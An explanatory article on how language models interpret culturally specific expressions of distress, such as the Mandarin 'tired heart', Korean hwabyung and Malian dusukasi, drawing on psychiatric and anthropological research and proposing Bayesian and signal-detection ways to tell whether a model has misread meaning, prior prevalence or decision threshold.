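# How language models interpret user self-reports that vary across cultures

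## What does a model have to interpret when a user describes distress?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People who use these chatbots sometimes give *self-reports*, which are statements about their own feelings, symptoms, situation or intentions. A doctor who hears a self-report can also examine the patient and question a relative, but a chatbot usually has only the words. The words people use for suffering differ between languages, regions and generations. Anthropologists and psychiatrists have studied these differences for decades, while computer scientists began much more recently to test how language models interpret them.

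### The tired heart

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot in Mandarin that her heart is tired, *xīnlèi*. If the chatbot took this literally, it would ask about chest pain and breathlessness and tell her to have her heart checked. Another Mandarin speaker would probably hear emotional exhaustion and ask what has been wearing her out. If she writes instead that she feels *qì dǔ*, "blocked air", a literal reading would suggest asthma or a stomach problem, and the chatbot would ask about wheezing and meals. The local reading is grief or feeling emotionally stuck, so it would be more useful to ask whether something has happened.

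The two expressions come from an article by Senyao Yu, Tania Rodriguez and Rachel Wu, published in *The Gerontologist* in August 2026. Sanford (2026) describes it for the University of California, Riverside, in *When a 'tired heart' gets lost in translation*. The article also covers Spanish. A patient who feels *apagado*, "dimmed", may be hopeless or emotionally numb, but a clinician may take it for simple fatigue. Reading "dimmed" literally can make the patient's condition seem less serious than it is, whereas reading "tired heart" literally makes exhaustion look like a possible heart condition.

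Yu, Rodriguez and Wu wrote a perspective article, a review with an argument, about older immigrants in American clinics. They document no mistranslation that led to a poor outcome, and they did not test chatbots. They did get the idea from software, though. Wu's laboratory was using tablets to coach older adults in English, and participants told the researchers about phrases that the tablets' translation feature could not handle. The article proposes an experiment that would give some clinicians a literal translation and others an explanation of what the phrase means locally, then compare their diagnoses. Until someone runs it, the tired heart example is a plausible account of how an error could happen, but there is no figure for how often it does.

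A model should also keep the literal reading alongside the local one, because a phrase that expresses distress may describe a bodily feeling too. Wu told Sanford that Chinese patients who speak of "heart fatigue" are describing what they understand to be happening in their bodies, not using a metaphor. *Depression, Constraint, and the Liver*, a study of Chinese medicine, makes a similar point about the character *yù*, translated as "stagnation", "blockage" or "depression". Chinese speakers use it for both emotional and physical feelings of blockage, and doctors of Chinese medicine look for it by asking questions and by feeling the pulse or abdomen. According to *Divergent Conceptualization of Embodied Emotions in the English and Chinese Languages*, Chinese also seems to have more everyday words than English that describe fear through sensations in the heart, gallbladder or liver.

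Cultural patterns in language don't determine what a particular person means. Mandarin speakers also talk about the mind in terms of the brain, and someone who types *xīnlèi* ("heart-tired") after a bad week at the office may not be expressing any belief about the heart. An older woman who says her air is blocked may be grieving and also have asthma. The model's reply has to allow for these possibilities.

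### Idioms of distress and cultural concepts of distress

*Xīnlèi* is an *idiom of distress*, a way of expressing suffering that members of a community share and understand. The anthropologist Mark Nichter set out the idea in 1981, in a study of Havik Brahmin women in South India. These women had little social support and few chances to air their feelings or seek advice outside the household. Physical complaints were an important way for them to express distress, and when the familiar ways failed, some women turned to less common ones. To understand such a complaint, a psychiatrist therefore has to ask what it means to the woman and the people around her, and what other ways she had to express distress.

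Researchers have since collected such idioms in many places. *Communication about distress and well-being* (White, Fay and colleagues, 2022) discusses post-earthquake fieldwork in Haiti that identified 17 of them, more than half built on the words for head or heart, such as a "turned head" or a "tight heart". The paper also describes a team that adapted a depression questionnaire for Nepal. Nepali has no word for depression, so the team used *man dukhne*, "heart-mind pain", which it considered close in meaning. English speakers also use idioms for distress but tend not to notice them. Respondents to a standard American depression questionnaire say whether they could "shake off the blues", a phrase that researchers in northern Uganda had to translate into Luo.

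The wider term is *cultural concept of distress*. It comes from DSM-5, the 2013 edition of the manual that American psychiatrists use for diagnosis, and covers the ways in which cultural groups experience, understand and communicate suffering. The manual's chapter on culture, the American Psychiatric Association's *Cultural Formulation*, distinguishes three types:

- A cultural syndrome is a cluster of symptoms and beliefs about them that tend to occur together in a group, and that people there recognise as a coherent pattern.
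- A cultural idiom of distress is a shared way of talking about personal or social troubles, and need not involve any particular symptoms.
- A cultural explanation is a label or a perceived cause that people in the group accept as accounting for an illness.

The same word often has more than one of these uses. "Depression" can name a disorder, serve as an idiom ("I feel depressed") or name a cause of distress, much as "stress" does.

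Earlier editions of the DSM used the term "culture-bound syndromes". Lewis-Fernández (2016), in *Culture and psychiatric classification*, gives two reasons why DSM-5 dropped it. First, early investigators, usually Western, exaggerated how specific a condition was to one place. All forms of distress, including the disorders in the manual, start somewhere and spread with the people who talk about them. Second, "syndrome" implies a fairly fixed set of symptoms, which only some local expressions of distress have. Many are loose collections of complaints and predicaments that change with the situation and the speaker's age, and they may cover misfortune as well as illness.

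The new term has critics too. White and colleagues point out that the DSM-5 glossary illustrates cultural concepts with nine examples, none of them an English-language term, which leaves the impression that culture shapes English speakers' distress less. Developers of language models make the same assumption when they treat culture as a list of exotic phrases to add to a system that otherwise understands people.

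A list of cultural concepts of distress would not work as a dictionary of diagnoses. The American Psychiatric Association says that a cultural concept seldom corresponds to a single DSM diagnosis. A concept may cover symptoms of several DSM disorders, or only part of what the manual treats as one disorder, with other concepts covering the rest. The concepts also change over time, and not everyone in a culture uses them.

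### Meaning, severity and intent

When a woman tells a model that her heart is tired, the model has to work out what her words mean, how severe her distress is, and what she intends. Researchers often test these together, but a model can get any one of them right and the others wrong.

*State inference* means estimating from a person's words what condition they are in and how severe it is. Knowing what an idiom means does not settle the severity, because people use the same idiom for both mild and severe distress. The American Psychiatric Association gives the example of someone in acute grief who uses the same expression as someone with a much more serious mental illness. So a model may correctly interpret *xīnlèi* as emotional exhaustion and still be unable to determine whether the woman needs a weekend off or urgent care. That depends on how long this has gone on, whether she sleeps and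 eats, whether she can still work, and how people around her would normally use the phrase.

A model can translate a user's words correctly and still misjudge severity if it applies criteria from another culture. DSM-5 defines a panic attack by at least four symptoms from a list of thirteen. Lewis-Fernández compares that list with a study of 100 Cambodian patients at a clinic in Massachusetts, all of whom had had a panic attack in the previous month. Ringing in the ears, a sore neck and headache were very common among them. Cambodians attribute these symptoms to *khyâl*, a wind-like substance that flows through the body and can do serious damage when its flow is disturbed, so ringing in the ears can be a frightening sign of impending deafness or stroke. None of the three symptoms is on the DSM-5 list, and a note in the manual excludes them from the required four. A model that checked a Cambodian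 user's message against the official criteria would therefore count too few symptoms.

*Intent inference* is estimating from a person's words what they mean to do or want to happen. The woman may want sympathy, advice about a difficult mother-in-law, or the name of a doctor, or she may be hinting that she does not want to go on living. As with Nichter's Havik women, a complaint about the body can be a bid for the family's attention when someone has few other outlets. A reply that treats it purely as a request for a diagnosis misses that purpose.

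Clinicians can use the Cultural Formulation Interview, a set of 16 questions in DSM-5, to ask patients how they would describe the problem in their own words, what troubles them most about it, and, later, what kinds of help would be most useful. A chatbot can ask the same questions, but a user may send one line and expect an answer to it.

People have varied reasons for seeking emotional support from chatbots. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 4,641 people in the United States and six European countries. Overall, 28.9% had used a chatbot for emotional support, from 20.2% in France to 59.0% in the United Kingdom. Among these users, 49.4% wanted to manage stress or anxiety, 42.5% were looking for encouragement, and 17.6% wanted relief from loneliness, but 44.9% said they had been experimenting out of curiosity. The same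 sentence about despair can come from someone in trouble or from someone who wants to see how the chatbot responds.

The researchers asked users to share their most recent request for emotional support and received 731 texts. Only 267 concerned mental wellbeing or relationships. Another 93 were about physical health and the body, 158 were about work or general knowledge, and most of the rest were filler or refusals.

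Other surveys give roughly similar figures. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026) reports that a fifth of a nationally representative sample of American adolescents and young adults had used chatbots for mental health advice. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for mental health support, including almost half of those with severe psychological distress. The last figure matters most for state inference because it suggests that the users most likely to ask for help are also those who would be harmed most if a model misjudged the severity of their distress.

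These numbers are less reliable than they look. Amat-Lefort and colleagues recruited from an online panel and used a single question to separate users from non-users. Their survey also relies on self-reports from different cultures, and they acknowledge that people may have understood "emotional support" differently in different languages. It covers only Western countries, so it doesn't measure how many people describe a tired heart to a chatbot in Mandarin, or heart-mind pain in Nepali.

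### Where a model gets its sense of a phrase

A language model learns what words mean from how they are used in text. Developers split an enormous amount of text into short pieces, often words or parts of words, and the model represents each piece as a long list of numbers. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly so that the pieces that actually came next would have been more probable. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar numbers. Further layers of the model adjust these numbers to fit the sentence, so "heart" is represented differently beside "surgery" than beside "broken". If *xīnlèi* often appears near descriptions of quarrels, overwork and wanting to be left alone, the model will associate it with exhaustion. Developers then train the model further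 on examples and ratings of good answers, which shapes how it replies, but most of what it learns about words comes from the first stage.

A model has little text from which to learn an expression that people say but seldom write. The words in it, such as "heart", "air" and "blocked", are common in writing, so the training text has many more examples of their literal meanings. People often describe distress aloud, and their words enter the training text only if somebody transcribes and publishes them. Private messages mostly stay private, and dialects and smaller languages have fewer books and websites. *Xīnlèi* is probably a poor example of the problem, since young Chinese people use it constantly online, where a current model could easily have learned it. An idiom that only the older women of one district use is much harder for a model to interpret.

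Outsiders cannot say how large the gap is because the leading developers publish little about their training text. The available evidence is indirect. Amat-Lefort and colleagues cite research showing that multilingual models carry English habits into other languages, producing unnatural vocabulary and syntax. That research concerns how models write, and a model could write stiff Mandarin while understanding it well. The professional literature, at least, is measurably lopsided. Lewis-Fernández cites a 2007 finding that only 3.7% of psychiatric research took place in low- and middle-income countries, where about 80% of the world's people live. A model that learns about distress from that literature learns mostly how patients in higher-income countries describe it.

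## How does the way people report distress differ between cultures?

The difference psychiatrists have studied most is whether patients report depression through *somatic symptoms*, which are felt in the body (such as fatigue or chest tightness), or through psychological symptoms (such as sadness and guilt). They call reporting distress in bodily terms *somatization*, and they long thought it typical of Chinese patients.

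### Depression in China

Much of the debate goes back to the American psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman, whose *Neurasthenia and Depression* (1982) described 100 patients diagnosed with neurasthenia at a psychiatric clinic in Hunan province. Chinese doctors at the time often gave this diagnosis, called *shénjīng shuāiruò* ("weakness of the nerves"), to people with headaches, dizziness, fatigue and poor sleep. Using the American criteria of the day, Kleinman diagnosed major depressive disorder in 87 of the patients, though few had come to the clinic complaining of low mood.

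The researchers judged that antidepressants gave 70% of the depressed patients substantial relief. A smaller share of patients cut back on seeking help, and a still smaller share felt that their troubles at work or at home had eased. For three quarters of the patients, the illness was mainly connected to work, where a complaint of weak nerves could explain poor performance or support a request for leave. The study had no placebo group, so the improvement doesn't prove that depression was the right diagnosis. But the results do suggest that the complaint served purposes that an antidepressant could not.

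Kleinman had no Western patients for comparison. Ryder, Yang and colleagues (2008), in *The Cultural Shaping of Depression*, compared 175 Chinese and 107 Euro-Canadian outpatients, who described their problems in their own words, answered a structured interview and filled in a questionnaire. The Chinese patients reported more somatic symptoms in their own words and in the interview, but not on the questionnaire. The Euro-Canadians reported more psychological symptoms in all three, and this difference was larger and more consistent than the difference in somatic symptoms.

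*Do the Chinese Somatize Depression?* (Parker, Cheah and Roy, 2001) compared Malaysian Chinese and Australian Caucasian outpatients with depression. Among the Malaysian Chinese patients, 60% named a somatic symptom as their main complaint, against 13% of the Australian Caucasians. On a checklist, however, the Chinese patients did not stand out for bodily symptoms, but they ticked fewer items about mood and thinking. The contrast therefore depends heavily on how someone asks, and a clinician who heard only the opening complaint would overestimate the difference between the groups.

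These findings are also becoming outdated. Chinese psychiatrists now mostly diagnose depression where they once diagnosed neurasthenia, and younger people now use the word "depression" freely.

### Why patients mention the body first

Patients may report physical symptoms because it is safer than reporting emotional ones. When Kleinman worked in Hunan, China had recently emerged from the Cultural Revolution, when low mood could look like political discontent. Weak nerves were a respectable medical problem. Psychological language can carry stigma elsewhere too. *Thinking too much* (Kaiser, Haroz and colleagues, 2015) cites a study from Nepal in which health workers described psychological trauma in words that people there associated with karma, and so stigmatised the patients they meant to help.

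Another explanation is that patients are describing what they feel, but understand the body differently. *Cultural concepts of distress and psychiatric disorders* (Kohrt, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2014) explains that Chinese neurasthenia involves a change in *qi*, a substance that people in much of East Asia associate with wind and its flow through the body. For a patient who thinks this way, one problem causes both weakness and unhappiness. Asking whether it is "really" physical or psychological imposes a division that the patient doesn't make. *Still Standing Inside* (Claudius, Shino and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 16 speakers of Khoekhoegowab, a Namibian language, about an idiom for trauma in which a terrible event has entered a person and remains standing inside. These speakers also described mental and physical suffering as closely linked.

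People can also use both vocabularies at once. *An ox sitting on One's chest*, a study of Turkish-speaking immigrants in the United Kingdom, describes participants who spoke of their "nerves" and also talked at length about hopelessness, guilt and emptiness.

Ryder and colleagues favoured a third explanation, that the Western emphasis on psychology is the more unusual habit. In their data, Chinese patients had no more difficulty than Euro-Canadians in identifying their emotions or describing them to others. Chinese patients' tendency to attend more to outside events than to inner feelings, which is not a sign of illness, accounted for the difference in somatic symptoms. Western patients have also had practice in using psychological language. White and colleagues point out that diagnostic labels, many of them first worded in English, have heavily influenced how people in the West talk about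 distress.

The best test of these explanations is a World Health Organization study, *An International Study of the Relation between Somatic Symptoms and Depression* (Simon, VonKorff and colleagues, 1999). It screened almost 26,000 patients at 15 primary-care centres in 14 countries and identified 1,146 with major depression. Of these, 69% had reported only bodily symptoms as the reason for their visit. The share ranged from 45% to 95% between centres and was higher where patients had no regular doctor (odds ratio 1.8). Yet when interviewers asked directly, only 11% denied having psychological symptoms. Half the depressed patients had several bodily symptoms that doctors could not explain. Neither figure varied significantly between centres.

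The result is evidence against the old idea that people in some cultures cannot recognise their own emotions. Its implications for stigma are less clear, because a patient may hide low mood from a doctor who knows the family and still admit it to a researcher. The study also counted only people whose answers indicated depression, so anyone who hid their low mood from the interviewer too was probably left out.

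The explanation that Western habits are the unusual ones fits the evidence best, but many depressed patients in Western primary care also mentioned only physical symptoms. Ryder and Parker recruited psychiatric outpatients, and someone who goes to a psychiatric clinic in Canada or Australia has often already decided that the problem is psychological. Some of the difference between East and West may therefore come from how patients reach a psychiatrist.

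The most useful finding for chatbots is the gap between what patients volunteered and what they acknowledged when asked. A user's first message is like what a patient volunteers to a stranger on a first visit to a clinic where they have no regular doctor. If people treat the two alike, a message that mentions only headaches is weak evidence of whether the user is also sad. The finding does not show whether models expect Chinese users to describe distress as physical symptoms.

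### The category fallacy

According to *Global Mental Health Research*, Kleinman also argued more generally that the cultural context of an emotional experience is central to deciding whether it is normal or pathological. Ignoring that context leads to what he called the *category fallacy*, in which a researcher takes a diagnosis developed in one culture, finds people elsewhere who meet its criteria, and concludes that the diagnosis means the same thing there.

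A translated questionnaire cannot expose this mistake. Every society has people who sleep badly and feel tired, so a depression scale will always find some cases. It will also miss any local symptom its designers left out. Horn, Sesay and colleagues (2020), in *Expressions of psychological distress in Sierra Leone*, note that most research on post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) outside North America and Europe has relied on lists of symptoms fixed in advance. Few of the researchers who used these lists checked whether the symptoms mattered locally.

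In South Asia, some men suffer from *dhat*, an illness they attribute to losing semen, which they regard as a precious end product of digestion. Its symptoms include weight loss and discoloured urine. The Sri Lankan anthropologist Gananath Obeyesekere imagined a South Asian psychiatrist finding men with these symptoms in the United States and concluding that Americans suffer from semen loss too. Americans would laugh, because the symptoms don't have that meaning for them. *Culture, Ageing and the Construction of Pain* credits Obeyesekere with the further point that many Western clinical concepts could look culture-bound to an outsider.

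Whether a behavior or fear is a symptom can depend on context. Horn and colleagues give the example of constant hand-washing and fear of touching other people, which might suggest a disorder in normal times but were sensible during Sierra Leone's 2014 Ebola outbreak. Avoiding reminders of a terrible event is a criterion for PTSD, but Claudius and colleagues cite research in Nepal where people considered it healthy to avoid the sites of wartime atrocities.

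A diagnosis developed in one culture may still be useful in another. Kleinman learned something from using American criteria in Hunan, and Claudius and colleagues cite evidence that Rwandans have the same PTSD symptoms as people elsewhere. The argument is that whoever applies a diagnosis in a new setting needs to show that it predicts something there, such as how long people stay ill, how well they function or which treatment helps them.

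Translating a local idiom directly into a diagnosis causes the same problem. Kaiser and colleagues describe how aid organisations in Liberia treated a local syndrome called Open Mole as PTSD, largely because PTSD fitted their medical outlook. Doing so invalidated people's accounts of their suffering and loss.

### Thinking too much

The Shona word *kufungisisa*, from Zimbabwe, means "thinking too much". *"Thinking a Lot" Among the Khwe of South Africa* cites a 1995 study by Patel, Simunyu and Gwanzura as one of the first academic descriptions of it. DSM-5 now lists it as a cultural concept of distress. Shona speakers treat it as both a symptom of distress and a cause of other problems, including pain and a feeling of pressure on the heart.

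Kaiser and colleagues reviewed 138 publications on similar idioms, of which 60 came from Africa, 41 from Southeast Asia and only four from the United States or Europe. The idioms usually describe worry or thoughts that keep returning. The most common causes were troubled relationships, such as a husband's infidelity, and money problems. But many Cambodians described dwelling on what had happened to them under Pol Pot.

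In 48 of the publications, "thinking too much" was mainly a symptom of a broader condition, and in 38 it was a condition in its own right. In Haiti, for instance, "people think a lot" is the name of a syndrome that includes poor sleep, loss of appetite and sitting with one's chin in one's palm. In another 27 publications it was the cause of an illness, and 18 described more than one use. Someone who says "I think too much" may therefore be naming an illness, describing one part of it or explaining how it began.

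The severity of "thinking too much" varies just as widely. Tiredness, poor sleep and headaches often accompanied it. In 19 publications, people believed that it could lead to madness, and in 14 that it could end in death, including by suicide. These beliefs affect how a listener should take the complaint. Vietnamese refugees in the United States regarded it as serious because it implied that a person had lost the inner harmony they were supposed to maintain. In some other communities, it carried less stigma than other mental disorders.

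"Thinking too much" overlaps loosely with psychiatric diagnoses. In several studies, researchers described imaginary patients with DSM disorders to local people and asked them to name the problem. The patients whom people described as thinking too much typically had depression, but a few had schizophrenia, and in some studies people saw only "problems" and no illness. In Uganda, one team noted that the repetitive thoughts, unlike those in clinical depression, did not centre on sadness or loss of pleasure. Among Cambodians, however, thinking too much was one of the best items for distinguishing three levels of PTSD severity.

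Much of this evidence is weak. Most authors compared lists of symptoms without diagnosing anybody, and about a fifth of those who named a matching disorder gave no reason for their choice. Some researchers doubt that comparing expressions of distress with psychiatric disorders is always appropriate. The Khwe of South Africa use "thinking a lot" to describe both personal worries and the poverty and exclusion they share, and the researchers who studied them warn against treating the phrase as a sign of illness.

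### Hwabyung

The Korean word *hwabyung* combines *hwa*, meaning both fire and anger, with *byung*, meaning disease. *Clinical Correlates of Hwa-Byung and a Proposal for a New Anger Disorder* (Min, 2008) describes a 49-year-old woman who came to a clinic with pent-up anger. She felt something pushing up in her chest and a heat that she had to cool with a fan. Her anger had begun 15 years earlier, just after her wedding, when she discovered that her husband had lied about his education and income. Her mother-in-law, who lived with them, treated her unfairly, and she kept quiet to preserve peace in the family. By the time she sought help, she was hitting her husband and throwing things at her children. She said she was not depressed and had never thought of suicide, and she still went to work every day.

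Heat and chest tightness in a woman of 49 might suggest menopause or heart disease, and a model should not dismiss either. To a Korean listener, they also suggest hwabyung, an illness linked to long-suppressed anger at unfair treatment. Using the word can change how a family behaves. Min reports that neighbours and relatives who learn that a woman has hwabyung usually know why she has it. They recommend treatments and tell her husband and mother-in-law what to do differently, and one or the other often begins to change. A woman who uses the word may partly want this.

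Lay people use "hwabyung" for anything from the bodily discomfort of chronic stress to a disordered state after trauma, and some Korean psychiatrists have argued that it means little more than stress. Among patients, it lasts more than ten years on average. The formal diagnosis requires a significant loss of functioning at work, in social life or in another important area. According to *How Suppressed Anger Can Become an Illness* (Suh, Lee and colleagues, 2021), estimates of its prevalence in Korea range from 4.2% to 13.3%, yet only 0.03% of the population used health services for it in 2019. Most people who would qualify for the diagnosis evidently never receive treatment under that name.

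Min cites a study of 118 patients who met criteria for hwabyung. Forty-two also had major depression, 22 had generalised anxiety disorder and smaller numbers had other disorders, but 18 had hwabyung alone. In another study, 15% had hwabyung alone. Min takes these patients as evidence for a separate anger disorder that the DSM should recognise, whereas several Western psychiatrists have regarded hwabyung as a form of depression or somatization. Patients with hwabyung alone fit Min's view better than those who also had other disorders. Results from an early, unblinded trial of the antidepressant paroxetine were also mixed. The drug lowered patients' overall scores for depression, anger and hwabyung, but had little effect on their hostility, their guilt or the feeling of a lump in the throat or upper abdomen.

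The question remains open. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Study protocol for a randomized, triple-blind, placebo-controlled trial of modified Ukgan-san*, still describe hwabyung as overlapping with depressive, anxiety, somatic and stress-related disorders. Min says that patients with hwabyung usually deny suicidal thoughts and express a strong will to live. But these statements are weak evidence that any one patient is not at risk of suicide, since more than a third of the 118 patients also had major depression.

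### Dusukasi

In rural Mali, women who speak Bambara use *dusukasi*, "crying heart", for the worst emotional distress. Lasater, Beebe and colleagues studied the term in the Sélingué district in 2016 (*Dusukasi—The Heart That Cries*, 2018). They asked 31 people, mostly women who were pregnant or had young children, to list the problems such women face. They then held group discussions and 30 longer interviews with mothers, midwives, health workers and mental health professionals.

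The women described a sequence that begins with *gèlèya*, difficulties such as poverty, a husband who withholds money, or rivalry with a co-wife. These bring *tôôrô*, pain of any kind, from a bruise to a hurt soul. Too much *tôôrô* leads to *hamin*, worry, and continued worry can end in *dusukasi*.

Each of the later stages also varies in severity. A woman may have "small" *hamin* when it is her turn to cook and she cannot pay for the ingredients. She sleeps and eats badly, but the worry may pass once her turn is over. Repeated worries lead to "big" *hamin*, in which a woman loses weight, talks to herself and sits among other people without following the conversation. Lasater and colleagues conclude that *hamin* can be either a symptom of *dusukasi* or a separate syndrome, depending on how long it has lasted.

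The verb used with *dusukasi* can indicate how severe the distress is. A woman who "feels" *dusukasi* is sad about something, as anyone might be. A woman who "has" *dusukasi* is exhausted, withdrawn and unable to concentrate or work. In extreme cases, participants said, she may lose touch with reality, die or kill herself. Translating both as "my heart is crying" would lose a distinction that matters for her safety.

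Lasater and colleagues did not diagnose anyone, and they advise caution in matching the idioms to Western disorders, even though having *dusukasi* (a crying heart) sounds like severe depression. They worked in one district with one ethnic group. The interviews were in Bambara and were translated into French and then English for the lead author, so some meaning may have changed. Bambara is also mainly a spoken language, so a language model's training data will contain few written examples of the difference between feeling *dusukasi* and having it.

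### How well an idiom predicts a disorder

Kohrt and colleagues measured the overlap between cultural concepts of distress and psychiatric categories. They found 45 studies, with 18,782 participants in all, that had measured both. The odds of general psychological distress were about five times as high among people who reported a cultural concept as among those who did not (pooled odds ratio 5.39).

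The probability that someone who uses an idiom is distressed depends on how common distress is in their group. Suppose that 5% of the people in a village who don't use the idiom are distressed. With an odds ratio of 5.39, about 22% of those who do use it would be distressed by the researchers' definition, so most would not be. If 20% of the non-users were distressed, about 57% of the users would be. The same words from two people should therefore lead to different estimates if distress is far more common in one person's group than in the other's.

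For depression, anxiety, PTSD and somatization, the studies disagreed too much for a single figure to be useful. Kohrt and colleagues rated only 27% of the studies as medium quality and the rest as low or very low. The higher-quality studies found weaker links, so the pooled figures may be too high.

People may disagree about who has a condition. In one study from the Democratic Republic of Congo, local informants identified 91 women as having a syndrome of worry, *maladi ya souci*, but only 41 of the women said they had it. Of 42 women whom the informants considered free of it, only 20 agreed. Overall, the informants and the women agreed in 61 of 133 cases, about as often as if the informants had tossed a coin. Anyone checking a model's answers therefore has to decide whose judgment to treat as correct.

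Clinicians can learn things from idioms of distress that a standard questionnaire misses. In Sri Lanka, according to Kaiser and colleagues, local idioms predicted how badly people were functioning even after researchers controlled for scores on a PTSD scale and a depression inventory. *The integration of idioms of distress into mental health assessments and interventions* (Cork, Kaiser and White, 2019) reviewed 29 papers that put such idioms to practical use.

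### One expression, many degrees of severity

Thinking too much, hwabyung and dusukasi each cover a range of severity, and only the context shows where in that range a speaker is. The same is true of familiar words. For *Tension and Other Idioms of Distress Among Slum Dwelling Young Men*, Wahid, Sarker and colleagues (2021) interviewed 60 men aged 18 to 29 in Dhaka, Bangladesh, chosen to cover a range of scores on a distress questionnaire. The men's main idiom was the English word "tension". It could mean a mild worry that spurred a man on, brooding with bodily complaints, or a state in which he enjoyed nothing and thought about suicide. An English speaker who assumed that "tension" meant ordinary stress would miss the danger some of these men were in.

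Some communities have separate terms for different severities of distress. Spanish speakers in Latin America distinguish between being a nervous person, which is socially acceptable; suffering from nerves, which is more serious; and having attacks of nerves, in which people may lose control and hurt themselves. Other communities have no such graded terms. Horn and colleagues collected 30 signs of distress from 75 interviews in Sierra Leone, in which people described acquaintances who had suffered emotionally. The only consistent label was *crase*, "crazy", which people used for psychosis but also for many other signs. People described mild and moderate distress in overlapping terms that they did not agree on, and the researchers concluded that a continuum described this distress better than separate disorders.

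When the wording doesn't show how severe the distress is, the listener has to ask, as with the tired heart, how long it has lasted and how it affects daily life. A system that gave each idiom a fixed severity would overestimate some speakers' distress and underestimate that of others, even if it translated every idiom perfectly. A man in Dhaka may have "tension" because he has an exam tomorrow. Another may have had "tension" for three months and stopped seeing his friends, and he needs a different reply.

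## How can one tell that a model has misread a report?

Suppose the man in Dhaka who has had "tension" for three months writes to a chatbot, and it suggests a breathing exercise. He needs more than that, but the reply alone doesn't show what went wrong. The model may not have learned what "tension" can mean in Dhaka. It may have learned this but treated serious depression as rare among young men there. Or it may have concluded that he was quite possibly depressed and still not recommended a doctor. These errors need different remedies, so a test is much more useful if it can tell them apart.

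### Meaning, prior and threshold

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, keeps the errors apart. Let *s* be a person's state, *r* the report they write and *c* their community. Then:

P(s | r, c) ∝ P(r | s, c) × P(s | c)

The left side is the *posterior*, the probability that the person is in that state, given the report. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so one calculates the right side for every possible state and scales the results to add up to 1. P(r | s, c) is the *likelihood*, or how often people in that community who are in that state write such a report. Knowledge of idioms belongs in this term. P(s | c) is the *prior*, the probability of the state before reading the report, based on how common it is in the community. To turn a posterior into a reply, a system also needs a *decision threshold*, the probability above which it acts.

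The following numbers are invented. In a certain community, 10% of the people who write to a chatbot are severely depressed. Of these, 30% use a particular phrase about the heart, compared with 5% of the other users. Among 1,000 users, 30 of the 100 who are severely depressed use the phrase, as do 45 of the other 900. So 30 of the 75 people who use the phrase are severely depressed, a posterior probability of 0.40.

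Suppose also that failing to recommend a doctor to a severely depressed person is four times as bad as recommending one needlessly. The system should then recommend a doctor when the probability of severe depression is above 0.20, where the two risks balance (0.20 × 4 = 0.80 × 1). The table compares a correct reader, human or machine, with three readers who each make one mistake.

| Reader | Use of the phrase: severely depressed / others | Prior | Posterior | Threshold | Recommends a doctor? |
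|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% / 5% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Wrong meaning | 5% / 10% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | No |
| Wrong prior | 30% / 5% | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Wrong threshold | 30% / 5% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | No |

The reader with the wrong meaning takes the phrase literally, as a heart complaint, and expects it more often from people who are not severely depressed, so it treats the phrase as evidence against severe depression. The reader with the wrong prior happens to give the right advice, but would alarm the user needlessly if the system also urged emergency care at probabilities above 0.60.

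Two errors can cancel out. A reader who believes that the phrase is only twice as common among severely depressed people as among others, and who starts from a prior of 0.25, also arrives at 0.40. This reader would pass a test that checked only the final rating, but would then misjudge the next phrase.

*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) shows how much the prior matters. It pooled 71 studies of whether people who had expressed suicidal thoughts later died by suicide. Expressing such thoughts was about equally strong evidence of later suicide among psychiatric patients (odds ratio 3.23) and people in other settings, such as primary care (3.86). But 3.9% of the psychiatric patients who had expressed them died by suicide, compared with 0.3% of those who had expressed them in other settings. Much of this thirteenfold difference arises because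 suicide is more common among psychiatric patients overall.

### Separating the errors in a model's answers

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of error a model is making. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined how language models decide whether a task calls for an external tool. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same accuracy (0.65 and 0.64, averaged over cases that needed the tool and cases that did not). But gemma-2-9b seldom used the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini used it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

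To tell such models apart, the researchers used signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human judgment. It needs two numbers: the hit rate H, which is how often a model acts when it should, and the false-alarm rate FA, which is how often it acts when it should not. The function z converts each rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. *Sensitivity*, d′, measures how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of case, and the *criterion*, c, measures how reluctant it is to act:

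d′ = z(H) − z(FA)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

A hypothetical model recommends help to 80% of severely depressed people who write in English and to 20% of the others who write in English. In Bambara, it recommends help to only 50% of severely depressed people. If its false-alarm rate in Bambara is 4.6%, its sensitivity (d′), or ability to distinguish severely depressed people from others, is about 1.7 in both languages, but its threshold for recommending help is higher in Bambara. If the false-alarm rate is still 20%, its sensitivity has halved, as one would expect if it misread the reports. Dong and colleagues also found that they could shift a model's threshold through training without significantly changing its sensitivity, so a model with a poor threshold may not need to learn more idioms.

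A tester cannot tell a wrong prior from a wrong threshold using yes-or-no answers alone. In the invented example, a reader with the right threshold of 0.20 but a prior of 0.027 would act on the same messages as the reader with the right prior and a threshold of 0.50. To find out which is wrong, the tester has to ask for the reader's probabilities.

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o estimated the chance that a man or a woman at a hospital was the doctor rather than the nurse, then estimated it again after learning which of them had performed surgery. The models also gave the likelihoods separately, so the researchers could calculate what the second estimate should have been. A tester could likewise ask a model how common severe depression is in a community, how often people there with and without it use a phrase, and how likely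 someone who uses the phrase is to have it, then check the third answer against the first two.

However, a model's stated probabilities may not reflect all the information it has. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked small open models whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states distinguished the texts well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts in reverse order, which a misplaced threshold cannot explain. When told what share of the texts came from an AI, models with only pretraining adjusted their answers too little, and most models with further chatbot training adjusted them too much. Judging authorship is very different from judging distress, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model given the correct prevalence will produce the correct posterior.

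### Equal scores, unequal distress

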